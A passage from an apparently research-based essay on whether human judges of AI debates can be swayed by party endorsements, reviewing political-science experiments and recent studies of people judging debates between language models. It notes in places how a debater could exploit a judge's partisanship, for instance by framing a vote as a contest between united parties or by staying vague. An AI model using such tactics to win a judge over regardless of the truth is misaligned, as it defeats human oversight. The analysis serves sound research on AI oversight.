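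More information can also make judgments worse. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* reports that even state legislators judged less accurately when researchers added clues of little predictive value. A long transcript could also make debate judges less accurate if the debaters fill it with facts that hardly bear on the question.

### What the details replace

People seem to use a party label partly to guess what a policy does. *What's in a Cue?* describes six experiments in the United States and Denmark in which a party cue alone led people to infer a policy's content and immediate consequences. Reading the details removes the need to guess, while thinking harder about the label only makes the guess more careful. This would explain why details weaken the cue and effort doesn't.

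Cohen expected people to interpret even the stated details in line with their party's position. Tappin and McKay's result counts against the strongest version of that claim, because adding details wouldn't weaken the endorsement's effect if readers interpreted every detail to fit the endorsement.

Even so, a reader who relies less on the party label may not be judging the policy for herself. The researchers caution, as the NOMIS Foundation reports, that some people may use policy details to make an informed choice while others search them for signs of what their own group would think. If a bill adds work requirements to a benefit, for example, a reader might decide that it sounds Republican and respond to that. The label would then have less effect on her because she had already inferred the party from the text.

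Deleting party names from a transcript might therefore do little to make the judge less partisan. An experiment could tell the two kinds of reader apart by varying a detail that affects people personally but isn't associated with either party, such as how often Medicaid pays for an eye examination. Someone who responds to that detail is probably responding to the policy.

Details also weakened the cue more on some issues than on others. This fits the finding in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* that information matters most on ideologically ambiguous policies, since readers have to guess the most about these.

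### Whether this contradicts the additive pattern

Tappin also worked on the 2023 experiment in which the effects of cues and arguments seemed simply to add up. The two results look incompatible, because the interaction, d, describes both how the cue changes the argument's effect and how the argument changes the cue's effect. If the effects simply add up, d is zero, so a text can't weaken the cue.

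The sign of d resolves part of the conflict. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* tested whether a leader's opposition makes an argument less persuasive. If the argument weakened the cue, it would be *more* persuasive to people who had seen the cue than to people who hadn't, because it would both give them a reason and reduce the leader's influence on them. So an argument can weaken a cue even when the cue doesn't make the argument less persuasive.

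This can't be the whole answer, because the messages in 2023 had similar effects with and without the cue. Any weakening must have been small, perhaps a point or two on a 100-point scale.

The kind of text probably explains more. A neutral description of an unfamiliar bill replaces what people had inferred about it from a leader's support. The 2023 messages instead argued against the leader's position, often on proposals people already understood. A Trump voter who reads that waterboarding produces poor intelligence doesn't learn what waterboarding is, so the message doesn't replace anything she had inferred from Trump's support.

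In an invented example, readers rate a bill from 0 to 100.

| What readers see besides the cue | Support if their party backs the bill | Support if their party opposes it | Average | Effect of reversing the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bill's title | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| The title and a neutral description | 55 | 45 | 50 | 10 |
| The title and an argument for the bill | 66 | 46 | 56 | 20 |

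The description halves the cue effect but leaves average support at 50, perhaps because half the readers like what they learn and the other half don't. The argument raises support by 6 points but doesn't change the cue effect. An experimenter who looked only at average support would wrongly conclude that the description had no effect.

On this account, party labels would lose some influence early in a debate, when the judge learns what the bill does. Later arguments would raise or lower her support for the bill without weakening the labels much further. To test this, researchers would have to assign the description and the argument separately, on the same issues and to the same kind of people. They would also have to write the texts carefully, because many facts both describe a policy and give a reason to oppose it, such as the fact that a sales tax is regressive.

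### Warning readers about their party

An easier approach is to warn readers about the party cue without giving them any information about the policy. Psychologists had some success with such warnings outside party politics. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) found that people judged a message more favourably if they liked its source, but that this bias usually disappeared when the researchers warned them about it.

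Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, applied the idea to party cues. If people follow their party because they want to be right and think its endorsement is a reliable guide, a warning that it isn't should weaken the cue. But people may also follow their party out of attachment, in which case the warning would have little effect. *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias* describes the view that disagreeing with a group one cares about is distressing and that adopting the party's position relieves the distress.

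Ferrari asked 798 American adults about eight policies and analysed the answers of those who identified with a party. Four policies concerned familiar disputes over the minimum wage, taxes on the rich, health care and checks on gun owners. The other four were obscure and included electronic filing for government agencies and more money for oceanography institutes. Each question gave a one-line proposal, such as raising the minimum wage by 10%. Some versions added that Republicans in Congress supported it and Democrats opposed it, or the reverse.

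All participants read instructions to think carefully. A randomly selected group also read that their party in Congress, like the other party, sometimes supports policies that many of its own voters wouldn't support if they thought carefully about them.

| Voters | Party supporting the policy | Effect of the cue on support | Change in that effect with the warning | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
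| Republicans | Republicans | +30.4 points | −13.8 | −24.9 to −2.6 |
| Republicans | Democrats | −26.0 points | −4.0 | −15.1 to +7.2 |
| Democrats | Republicans | −20.2 points | +6.0 | −0.8 to +12.9 |
| Democrats | Democrats | +5.2 points | +0.5 | −5.6 to +6.5 |

By these figures, the warning nearly halved the effect of a Republican endorsement on Republicans. Among Democrats, it seemed to reduce the drop in support caused by a Republican endorsement from about 20 points to 14, though this could be due to chance. The warning had no clear effect when Democrats endorsed the policy.

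Democrats had little room to respond to their own party's endorsement, because 85% of them supported the policies without any cue. That limit can't explain why Republicans ignored the warning when their party was opposed. The reason may be that the warning mentioned only mistaken support. Republicans whose party opposed a policy had read that Democrats in Congress sometimes support things their own voters wouldn't want, but nothing about their own party opposing a policy by mistake. The wording doesn't account for the Democrats' 6 points, but that figure is uncertain.

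The size of the Republican result is also open to doubt. Without a cue, about 61% of Republicans supported the policies. An increase of 30 points would bring them to 92%, slightly above the level among Democrats whose own party was in favour, which is surprising for a list that includes higher taxes on the rich. Ferrari's regression uses Democrats as its reference group. In a standard regression with that setup, the Republican figures measure how far the effect among Republicans differs from the effect among Democrats, so we have to add the Democratic figure to get the full effect among Republicans. On that reading, the endorsement raised Republican support by about 10 points and the warning removed about 8 of those points, an estimate roughly as uncertain as the 6 points for Democrats. Ferrari treats the larger figures as the full effects among Republicans.

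The results for individual policies are inconclusive. Nearly all were in the expected direction, but only the result for taxes on the rich was statistically significant.

The warning still seems to have had an effect that a request to think carefully didn't. People who read it became less confident that they could infer a policy's content from the party endorsing it. Because they had learned something about the value of the cue rather than simply thought harder, Ferrari's result is compatible with Tappin and Mckay's finding that effort alone doesn't help.

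Giving people a more specific reason to distrust an endorsement also weakens its influence. Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when they read that lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors was behind its position. A debater who can't deny that most Democrats voted for a bill could similarly point to the donations they received. But a dishonest debater could use the same tactic to discredit an endorsement that the judge would have been right to trust.

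### When careful readers defend their side better

People can also use information and effort to protect what they already believe. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies of whether it deters murder. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, a pattern called *biased assimilation*. *Neural Predictors of Changes in Party Closeness after Exposure to Corruption Messages* explains that people accept confirming evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically, so they can find support for their views in mixed findings.

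According to Ferrari, Taber and Lodge (2006) gave people opposing political arguments of similar strength and told them to put their feelings aside and be as objective as possible. People still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. They also put more effort into the arguments they disagreed with, and used that effort to think of objections. Ferrari also cites a 2013 experiment by Petersen and colleagues in which partisans thought harder when their party took an unusual position, but still followed the party.

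If effort mostly goes into finding objections, the best reasoners might be the most partisan. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, found that people more inclined to reflect showed more ideological bias in their reasoning. On climate change, gun control and nuclear power, people who score highest on measures of analytical thinking are the most divided along political lines. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* suggests this could happen because educated people are better at recognising partisan cues and producing arguments for their own position.

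Reflective and educated people may be further apart only because they know better what their side thinks, with reflection itself contributing nothing. Researchers can't settle this by comparing people who already differ in both reflection and knowledge of their side's views. When Tappin and Mckay manipulated effort, it didn't reduce the influence of the party cue, but their result is also no evidence that effort makes partisanship worse.

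A stronger prediction is that people who mentally argue against a message will show backlash, also called backfire. Most later evidence, including Coppock's experiments, is against this. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that partisans who know their own party's view still openly consider the other party's view, and that exposure to it can make them more moderate.

The partisans in that study rated policies on a continuous scale, but a debate judge has to pick a winner, so the lack of backfire is less reassuring than it looks. A Democrat might read two equally good cases about a Medicaid expansion and give the case for it 6 out of 7 and the case against it 4. Even if the opposing case made her slightly less keen on the expansion, and so did not backfire, she would still name the debater she already agreed with when asked who argued better.

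Taber and Lodge's participants made this kind of comparison, and they favoured their own side even though they were told to be objective. Some of that favouritism may be reasonable, since a person with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of evidence against it. But AI debate needs a judge who can recognise when the side she disagrees with has the better case.

An alternative is to ask the judge for her opinion before and after the debate and reward the debater who moved her. This would use the finding that people do shift toward arguments they dislike. But if a judge starts at 90 out of 100 in favour of the expansion, the opponent can move her by up to 90 points but the supporter by only 10.

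### Judges in and out of court

Judges compare opposing arguments for a living, so we might expect them to be less swayed by politics than the public is. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public on two invented legal cases. Each case depended on an ambiguous law, and the researchers varied a detail that was legally irrelevant but politically charged.

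In one case, a group had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this counted as leaving junk or debris. Some read that the group were construction workers, and others that they were helping immigrants. Members of the public split about evenly on the construction workers but found against the immigrant-aid group by 65% to 35%. Clear majorities of judges and lawyers found no violation in either version.

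The other case concerned a police officer who passed confidential information about an investigation to a family planning centre. The law was unclear on whether he was guilty only if he knew this was illegal. Whether the centre was described as pro-life or pro-choice, most judges and lawyers decided that he had broken the law, while the public was close to evenly divided.

To look for political bias, Kahan and colleagues measured each person's cultural outlook, such as how far they favoured equality over hierarchy. In the police case, 60% of people with an egalitarian and individualist outlook saw a violation when the centre was pro-life, against 52% when it was pro-choice. People with the opposite outlook were about as likely as the first group to see a violation when the centre was pro-choice, but the two groups diverged when it was pro-life. Neither the judges' nor the lawyers' decisions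 varied with their outlook. The law students showed only modestly less bias than the public.

This counts against the view that reflection always magnifies bias. Kahan and colleagues cite earlier research in which state judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of reflective thinking, compared with about 0.65 for the public, so on that view the judges should have been more biased than the public. The researchers think legal training gives judges what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called *situation sense*, a practised ability to notice the features of a case that matter to its outcome. On this account, judges are good at seeing that who left the water makes no legal difference, and that skill takes more than effort.

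The researchers couldn't assign people to become judges, so something other than training might explain the difference. The judges had also volunteered, mostly at judicial conferences. The sample was large enough for a better than 80% chance of detecting a bias half as strong as the public's, but the researchers could easily have missed a weaker one.

The judges lost their advantage on questions that weren't legal. When asked about the risks of climate change or legalising marijuana, they divided along cultural lines, as the public did. Some of these questions are largely factual, so a debate organiser can't expect impartial verdicts from judges just by keeping to matters of fact.

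Unlike the questions about risk, the two legal cases were covered by a shared professional understanding of which considerations count. No such standard exists for a debate about whether a state should expand Medicaid, and a court judge would probably be about as partisan as anyone else in deciding it. She would be a better choice for a debate about whether the text of the bill allows the state to drop someone's coverage.

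## How cues and arguments work when two sides are heard

A debate judge hears two cases about one fixed question and must choose between them. Most of the experiments described so far gave people a single article or message. The article in Bullock's experiment quoted supporters and opponents of the Medicaid bill, and the Californians in Boudreau and MacKenzie's study read a brief argument from each side. But neither study made one side's case stronger to test whether the stronger case would win.

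Research on persuasion by AI can have the same gap. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), each participant talked with an AI or a human who argued for one assigned stance. Among people who had initially opposed that stance, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Coaching elite human debaters didn't close the AI's lead, but slowing the AI down to a human's output did. In an AI debate, the opponent can write just as fast, so this advantage should mostly disappear. The outcome then depends on how the two cases differ and on what else the judge brings to the decision.

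### What remains when two arguments cancel

In the invented example used earlier, a judge's support for a bill starts at 50 out of 100. Her party's opposition lowers it by 10, and a good argument for the bill raises it by 6. Suppose the other debater now gives an equally good argument against the bill, which lowers her support by 6. If these effects simply add up, the two arguments cancel and her support ends at 40. Her party's position alone would have produced the same result, even though she responded to both arguments and may have read them in full.

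On these assumptions, the side with the better case wins only if its lead over the other side is larger than the cue effect.

| Her party's position | Argument for the bill | Argument against it | Final support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | +9 | −6 | 53 | For |
| Opposed (−10) | +6 | −6 | 40 | Against |
| Opposed (−10) | +9 | −6 | 43 | Against |
| Opposed (−10) | +18 | −6 | 52 | For |

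The lead she needs also depends on where she starts. A judge who starts at 58 already leans toward the bill, so she will vote for it if the case for it is better by just over 2 points, while a judge who starts at 30 needs a lead of more than 30 points.

Experiments suggest that a party's opposition and a typical argument move opinion by similar amounts. In Bullock's first experiment, reversing the party cue moved readers by 11% of the scale. If a party's support and its opposition have equal and opposite effects, its opposition alone moves them by about 5.5%. Coppock puts the effect of a typical persuasive message at about five points. An ordinary argument would therefore roughly offset the party's opposition if nobody answered it, but would fall well short if it met a decent reply.

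Using several judges would help if they came from both parties. Suppose 100 judges start at an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 25, and the case for the bill is better by 3 points. Without a cue, about 55 of them vote for the bill. If all of them belong to the party that opposes it, only about 39 do. But if half belong to the other party, and its support raises their opinion by 10 points, about 70% of that half vote for the bill, as do about 54 of the 100 judges overall. The cue still changes many individual verdicts, but the majority supports the bill, as it would without the cue.

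This works so well only because the two halves start with the same views and respond equally to their parties. Democrats and Republicans start far apart on Medicaid, and Bullock's two groups differed in how they weighed the bill's content against the party cue. In practice, a balanced panel would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Judging one candidate or two

Some older experiments suggest that comparing two sides makes people rely more on party labels. In the studies by Riggle and colleagues (1992) that Bullock's online appendix summarises, the 200 students who judged a single candidate relied mainly on his votes on six policies, while the 538 who compared two candidates relied mainly on party.

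Rahn (1993), in *The Role of Partisan Stereotypes in Information-Processing about Political Candidates*, used a format closer to an AI debate. She showed 162 students and other adults from around a university a video of candidates debating. Each candidate gave his position on each of six issues in one to three sentences. Some viewers learned the candidates' parties and others didn't. Bullock later calculated the effects from her data.

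| What people judged | Effect of party | Effect of issue positions or voting record |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate (Riggle and colleagues) | 3% | 23% |
| Two candidates (Riggle and colleagues) | 10% | 1% to 2% |
| Debate without party labels (Rahn) | not applicable | 11% to 14% |
| Debate with party labels (Rahn) | 7% | 1% to 6% |

Rahn contrasted two ways of judging a politician. In *data-driven* processing, viewers build an impression from what the candidate says. In *theory-driven* processing, they start from what they expect of a Democrat or a Republican and fit the candidate to it. Rahn's viewers seem to have relied on what the candidate said when they had no party label, but on their expectations of the party once they had one.

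If we take the middle of each range, the effect of the candidates' positions fell by about 9 points when viewers knew the parties, from 12.5% to 3.5%, whereas in the additive pattern it would have stayed the same. This fall is larger than the effect of the labels themselves, which moved opinion by 7 points. But the estimate is imprecise. If Rahn had divided her participants evenly among four conditions, and their attitudes had a standard deviation of 25% of the scale, the standard error of the fall would be about 8 points. Her result is more convincing alongside that of Riggle and colleagues, who had over three times as many participants when they asked about two candidates.

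Comparison may have this effect because it takes more mental work. A student reading about one candidate can count how many of his six votes she likes. With two candidates, she has to keep track of twelve votes and decide whether agreeing with one man on school prayer makes up for disagreeing with him on defence. The party labels give her a single difference to judge by. *Cognitive strategies and candidate evaluations* supports this account with a survey experiment in which people weighed separate pieces of information when judging one candidate but switched to a heuristic strategy when comparing two.

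If the same holds for AI debate, hearing the other side, which is supposed to protect the judge from being misled, also gives her a reason to use the party label. A transcript with forty claims on each side is much harder to add up than twelve votes.

Riggle and colleagues also found that people drop some shortcuts when they have more information. Students who had only a photograph rated attractive candidates much more highly, but looks made no difference when students also knew the candidates' parties and positions. Party still influenced their ratings, probably because, unlike looks, it is relevant to a candidate's politics.

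However, all of these participants were judging politicians, and party should matter more in judging a politician than in judging a debate about one Medicaid bill. In Rahn's study, the party label also described the speaker, so it could affect how participants judged everything he said. An AI debater belongs to no party, and the endorsement it cites is only one of many statements it makes.

Later research on candidates is also less discouraging. Peterson (2017) found that voters give less weight to sharing a party with a candidate as they learn more about the candidates. *The Limits of Partisan Loyalty* notes that competing information can rival partisanship when it concerns salient issues. Bullock's readers, who judged a bill and heard from both sides, responded more to the bill than to the parties. So although the older studies show that comparison can push people towards party labels,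 they are a poor basis for predicting how far it would do so in a long policy debate.

### What people use when the labels are gone

If debaters were forbidden from mentioning parties, judges might pay more attention to the positions being debated, but they might also turn to other shortcuts. Rahn's viewers paid much more attention to the candidates' positions when they had no party labels. Kirkland and Coppock (2017), in *Candidate Choice Without Party Labels*, asked people to choose between imaginary candidates whose features varied at random, with or without party labels. Without the labels, voters gave more weight to the candidates' experience. Republicans paid more attention to the jobs that candidates had held, and Democrats to their time in politics.

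Voters can reasonably consider a candidate's experience. The equivalent in a debate about a bill would be the credentials of the people each side cites. A debater who can't mention that Democrats support the Medicaid expansion could mention that a doctors' association does, and the judge might rely on that just as heavily. This may be an improvement if the doctors know more about the bill than the legislators do, but it doesn't mean she is weighing the arguments.

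Party labels also affect how precise a speaker needs to be. Bullock's appendix describes an experiment by Tomz and van Houweling (2009), who asked 1,001 American adults to choose between candidates with vague or precise positions on government services. Adding party labels raised the vote share of vague candidates by 1.3% relative to precise ones, and by 5.3% when the vague candidate came from the voter's own party. Voters presumably filled in the missing details with what they expected from their party, much as Cohen's students did with the job programme.

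A debater defending the position of the judge's party could benefit in the same way by staying vague. But the effect is small, and candidates described in a survey have no opponent pressing them for details. An opponent in an AI debate has good reason to ask how much the bill would cost and who would pay.

### Strong arguments against weak ones

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether people side with the better argument. They asked Americans about offshore drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposal to let some immigrants who had come to the country as children stay legally. Participants read an argument for the policy and one against it. The researchers had tested the arguments on other people beforehand, so they could pair a strong argument with a weak one or two of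 similar strength.

They also varied what participants knew about the parties. One group read no endorsements. A second group read that one party tended to favour the policy and the other to oppose it, but that the parties weren't far apart. A third group read the same endorsements, but also read that the parties were far apart and internally united.

When the parties weren't polarised, people generally sided with the stronger argument, even if their own party was on the other side. When the parties were polarised, people followed their party even if it had the weaker argument. They were also more confident in these opinions, although the arguments had influenced them less.

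The simple sum doesn't easily explain this result, because it treats the cue effect and the arguments' lead as fixed. Polarisation seems to have changed both, making endorsements more powerful and arguments less so. In an invented example, a judge whose support for a bill starts at 50 might end at 54 when the parties are close together, because her party's opposition lowers it by 4 points and the better argument raises it by 8. If the parties are described as bitterly divided, the same opposition might lower her support for the same bill by 12 points and the same argument might raise it by only 3, leaving it at 41.

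Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found no such loss in the effect of arguments, although they ran their experiment eight years later, when the country was hardly less polarised. Their result is the better guide to what usually happens, because they covered 24 issues and Druckman and his colleagues covered only two. But their participants read only one argument. A participant who read an argument against her party leader's position had only the leader's word to set against it. If she had also read an argument for her party's side, she could have adopted that one and dismissed the other, and polarisation may encourage people to do this. The two studies might therefore both be right about the situations they tested. An AI debate is closer to the situation Druckman and his colleagues tested, because the judge hears both sides.

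Debaters could also take advantage of this difference. The side with the weaker case would gain by describing the vote on a bill as a contest between two united parties, and its opponent would gain by pointing to the legislators who voted with the other party.

However, judges are sometimes right to resist a debater's words. Druckman (2001) asked 464 undergraduates to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease outbreak. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised the problem to show that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost. Party endorsements produced preference reversals of 40% to 46%, but they also reduced the reversals caused by the wording by 25% to 37%.

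The wording contained no reason to prefer either programme, so the students who followed their party instead were ignoring a trick. A judge who relies partly on her party would be harder to sway with either a good argument or a clever phrase. Whether that makes her verdicts better or worse depends on how often the debaters use each.

### Why a debate may not add up

The sum doesn't account for debaters answering each other. It counts the argument against the bill as a separate consideration on the other side. In Irving and colleagues' vacation example, Bob's reply about the expedited passport removes Alice's objection to Bali without adding a new reason to go.

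If the judge of the Medicaid bill sees the argument against it refuted in this way, that argument's −6 becomes zero and the argument for the bill keeps its full 6 points. The bill does better than it would in a draw, but with her party opposed, the judge still ends at 46 and votes against it, even though the opponent lost the exchange.

Matched arguments may also fail to cancel out because people don't weigh them equally. In Coppock's flat-tax experiment, Democrats on Mechanical Turk moved about half as far as Republicans after reading a Republican senator's article. If our judge gives half weight to the argument against her party's position and full weight to the argument for it, she gains 3 points, loses 6 and ends at 37. Two equally good arguments would then leave her closer to her party's position than the endorsement alone did.

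A long text could have the opposite effect. Tappin and McKay found that policy information weakens the party cue, and a debate contains a lot of it. If the information halves the cue effect from 10 points to 5, a lead of 6 is enough to win, and she ends at 51. In this example, the outcome depends on whether the details reduce the cue effect by more than the opponent's reply reduces the lead. No experiment described here measured both reductions in the same people.

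Little suggests that new arguments can keep adding to their effect, while a repeated endorsement can't. That also needs adjusting when an opponent can produce new arguments. A longer debate then helps the better case only if its lead keeps growing, which would happen if the weaker side ran out of good arguments first. If both sides have an equal supply, neither gains a lead, however long the debate.

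### Endorsers on both sides

Real votes seldom give a judge as clear a signal from her party as the examples so far do. In one version of Bullock's article, nine House Democrats voted against the expansion and seven House Republicans voted for it. A debater arguing for the expansion before a Republican judge could truthfully say that seven members of the judge's party had voted against their party to support it.

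Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, give some reason to think this would work. In their survey experiment about an energy law, people were less inclined to interpret information through their party when the law had cross-partisan support, meaning support from some members of each party. A bipartisan consensus didn't have that effect. Cross-partisan support may make either position acceptable, so a reader doesn't have to choose between the law and her party.

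The opponent would reply that 62 Republicans voted the other way. That is true, and it is better evidence of what the party thinks than the seven exceptions are. A judge who hears both numbers knows more than one who hears only the seven, so the debate works as its designers want, with each side correcting the other's selective use of the facts. But the result is a more accurate party cue, which could influence her more than a less accurate one would.

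Endorsements from both sides don't necessarily cancel out. According to Bullock's appendix, Baum and Groeling (2009) studied 1,610 students and found that praise or criticism of the president affected them more when it came from their own party. If a Democratic judge hears that a prominent Democrat opposes the expansion and a prominent Republican supports it, the Democrat's endorsement will probably pull the judge towards opposing it, while the Republican's will probably have only a weak effect.

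The timing of the verdict may matter too. The same appendix reports that Druckman and colleagues (2010) told some participants that both parties endorsed a candidate. At the end of the study, the endorsement had no effect on how people intended to vote, but two weeks later it had an effect of 12% to 16%. This result is surprising and comes from 416 people, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it is real, a judge who deliberates for two weeks could be more affected by an endorsement than one who answers at once.

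### Asking who argued better

The calculations above assume that the organiser asks the judge whether she supports the bill. Organisers could instead ask which debater made the better case. Because a party's vote is not either debater's own argument, a judge could decide that it has no bearing on the quality of their reasoning. If she set aside both the vote and her own starting opinion, a case that was better by any margin, even 3 points, would win, though she might still oppose the bill.

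People are unlikely to manage this separation completely, since Taber and Lodge's participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger even when told to be objective. But partial separation still helps. If a fifth of the 10-point cue effect carries over into her judgment of the arguments, the better case needs a lead of just over 2 points instead of 10. If half carries over, it needs more than 5. The experiments on party cues mostly measured support for policies, so they provide little evidence of how much carries over.

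Instructions might reduce partisan reasoning. Bolsen and colleagues found that it also weakened when they gave people an explicit inducement to form an accurate opinion. This is compatible with the finding that effortful thinking makes no difference to the party cue, because a partisan can put a lot of effort into defending her side. An inducement to be accurate gives her a reason to consider whether her side is wrong.

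The two questions also serve different purposes. If people want to know whether the state should expand Medicaid, a verdict on the debaters' skill helps only to the extent that the better case tends to be the correct one. Leaving out the parties' positions could also remove useful evidence. When the judge can't check a technical question herself, the fact that legislators who share her aims studied the bill and rejected it may be the best information she has. If she is asked only who argued better, she would have to ignore that information.

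## How people judge AI debates and information-heavy AI arguments

Researchers have tested human judges of AI debates mostly on questions of fact, where an answer key shows who was right. In two recent studies, debates made people more accurate, but over half of those who started with the wrong answer kept it. The debates were around 500 or 600 words long, slightly shorter than Bullock's article about Medicaid. Neither study looked at party endorsements, but both show how judges respond to a case against something they already believe.

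### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

In each session, a judge read a claim (for example, that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones), said whether it was true, and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources that the judge couldn't consult. She could question either debater after a round, and then gave a final verdict and explained it. For comparison, the researchers also ran sessions of *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which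 is wrong about half the time. They collected 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The study reports that debate helped mainstream judges most because it compares accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, a difference of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics.

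Hearing both sides helped judges keep correct answers. Judges abandoned a correct answer about half the time when a lone consultant argued against it, but only about 15% of the time in debates. The comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the researchers ran the consultancy sessions first and then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well.

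The study is also a weaker test of prior beliefs than it seems. Sceptics started out nearly as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general view of COVID-19 can't have given them much guidance on which specific claims were true. Someone who thinks the virus came from a laboratory has no obvious reason to believe or doubt that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, whereas a Democrat judging a Medicaid expansion usually has a much clearer idea of which side she ought to be on. Rahman and colleagues asked the judges about their politics but left political stance out of their statistical model of the debate results, so the model can't show whether liberals and conservatives responded differently.

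One of the debates shows how a judge can pick the better arguer and still get the answer wrong. The claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and the answer key marked it false. The debater defending the claim cited a study of blood donors in which 43% of men had plasma rich in antibodies, compared with 29% of women. The opponent replied that women's antibodies last longer. The judge first called the claim false, with a confidence of 53, but ended by calling it true, with a confidence of 78. She explained that "Debater A wins hands down" and that the opponent had changed the subject.

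This is a reasonable assessment of the exchange, because the opponent had conceded that men may start with more antibodies. Organisers who ask which side argued better, hoping to keep party loyalty out of the verdict, would have counted her answer as good, but on this question it would have led them away from the answer in the key.

### Judges whose beliefs favoured one answer

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built their questions so that a general belief would favour one specific answer. For example, they first asked whether humans had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then asked whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights, or had funded exploratory research and given up. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably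 choose the second answer, which is false.

The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. One debater pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge could not ask questions. Carro and colleagues ran such debates on ten scientific and technological topics, including quantum computers, black holes and nuclear fusion, and analysed the decisions of 507 people in five experiments.

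In the main result, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in a group of 92 judges. Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone. One group of 127 gained 11 points and the other, of 105, gained 4. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose 10 points, from about 48% to 59%. This is a fairer estimate than the 16 points in the main result because the group of 92 happened to start below 50%, so its score would probably have risen a little even if some people had just guessed again.

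Readers can also calculate from the published percentages how often judges switched to the right answer and how often they switched away from it.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64% | 71% | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
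| Carro and colleagues, correct general belief | 65% | 70% | 38% | 12% |
| Carro and colleagues, mistaken general belief | 28% | 44% | 33% | 28% |

People with a mistaken general belief corrected their wrong answers almost as often as people with a correct general belief. This resembles the parallel movement that Coppock found with political arguments. But most people with the mistaken belief were still wrong after the debate, because so many had started with wrong answers. They may also have been more likely to abandon a correct answer, perhaps because it didn't fit their general belief. But only 40 of them had a correct answer to abandon, so the 28% is a rough figure.

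If party loyalty works like these general beliefs, a judge who starts on her party's side will usually stay there, even though she is as open to the other case as anyone else. But the judges in this study were unsure of themselves before the debate, when the group of 92 rated their confidence at 58 out of 100 on average, so committed partisans may be harder to move. Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence about confident people. Judges who started out wrong with a confidence of 70 or more ended up right a third of the time.

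Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief spreads to related questions by asking 89 judges about a different aspect of the topic after the debate. For example, a judge who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial or test flight. Judges got 58.4% of these questions right, almost the same as the judges who answered the question they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but 58.4% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

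### Panels and confident judges

Combining judges' verdicts helped, but it didn't correct mistakes that most of the judges shared. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 artificial panels of three and counted their votes. The share of panels with a correct majority rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Where most members held the correct general belief, the share rose from 67% to 83%. Where most held the mistaken one, it rose from 19% to only 42%, and these panels did no better than single judges with the same belief. A panel drawn mostly from one party could have the same problem.

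Talking in small groups after reading the debate didn't make judges more accurate either. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

Among judges who read debates, accuracy was 61% overall but 74% for those whose confidence was at least 75. Giving confident verdicts more weight might therefore help, but it would be risky for a political question, since Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus found that polarisation made people both more partisan and more confident.

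### Earlier debates about hidden texts

In the best-known earlier experiments, judges answered questions about a text hidden from them, so they had less reason to prefer one answer at the start. According to Carro and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. Rahman and colleagues report that human judges in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading-comprehension questions.

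These results were more encouraging than those of two 2022 experiments, in which short debates did not make judges more accurate on similar questions. But hiding the text from the judge gives debate an unusual advantage, because the judge can learn about the story only from the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debates without this advantage and found that they offered little benefit over answering the question directly.

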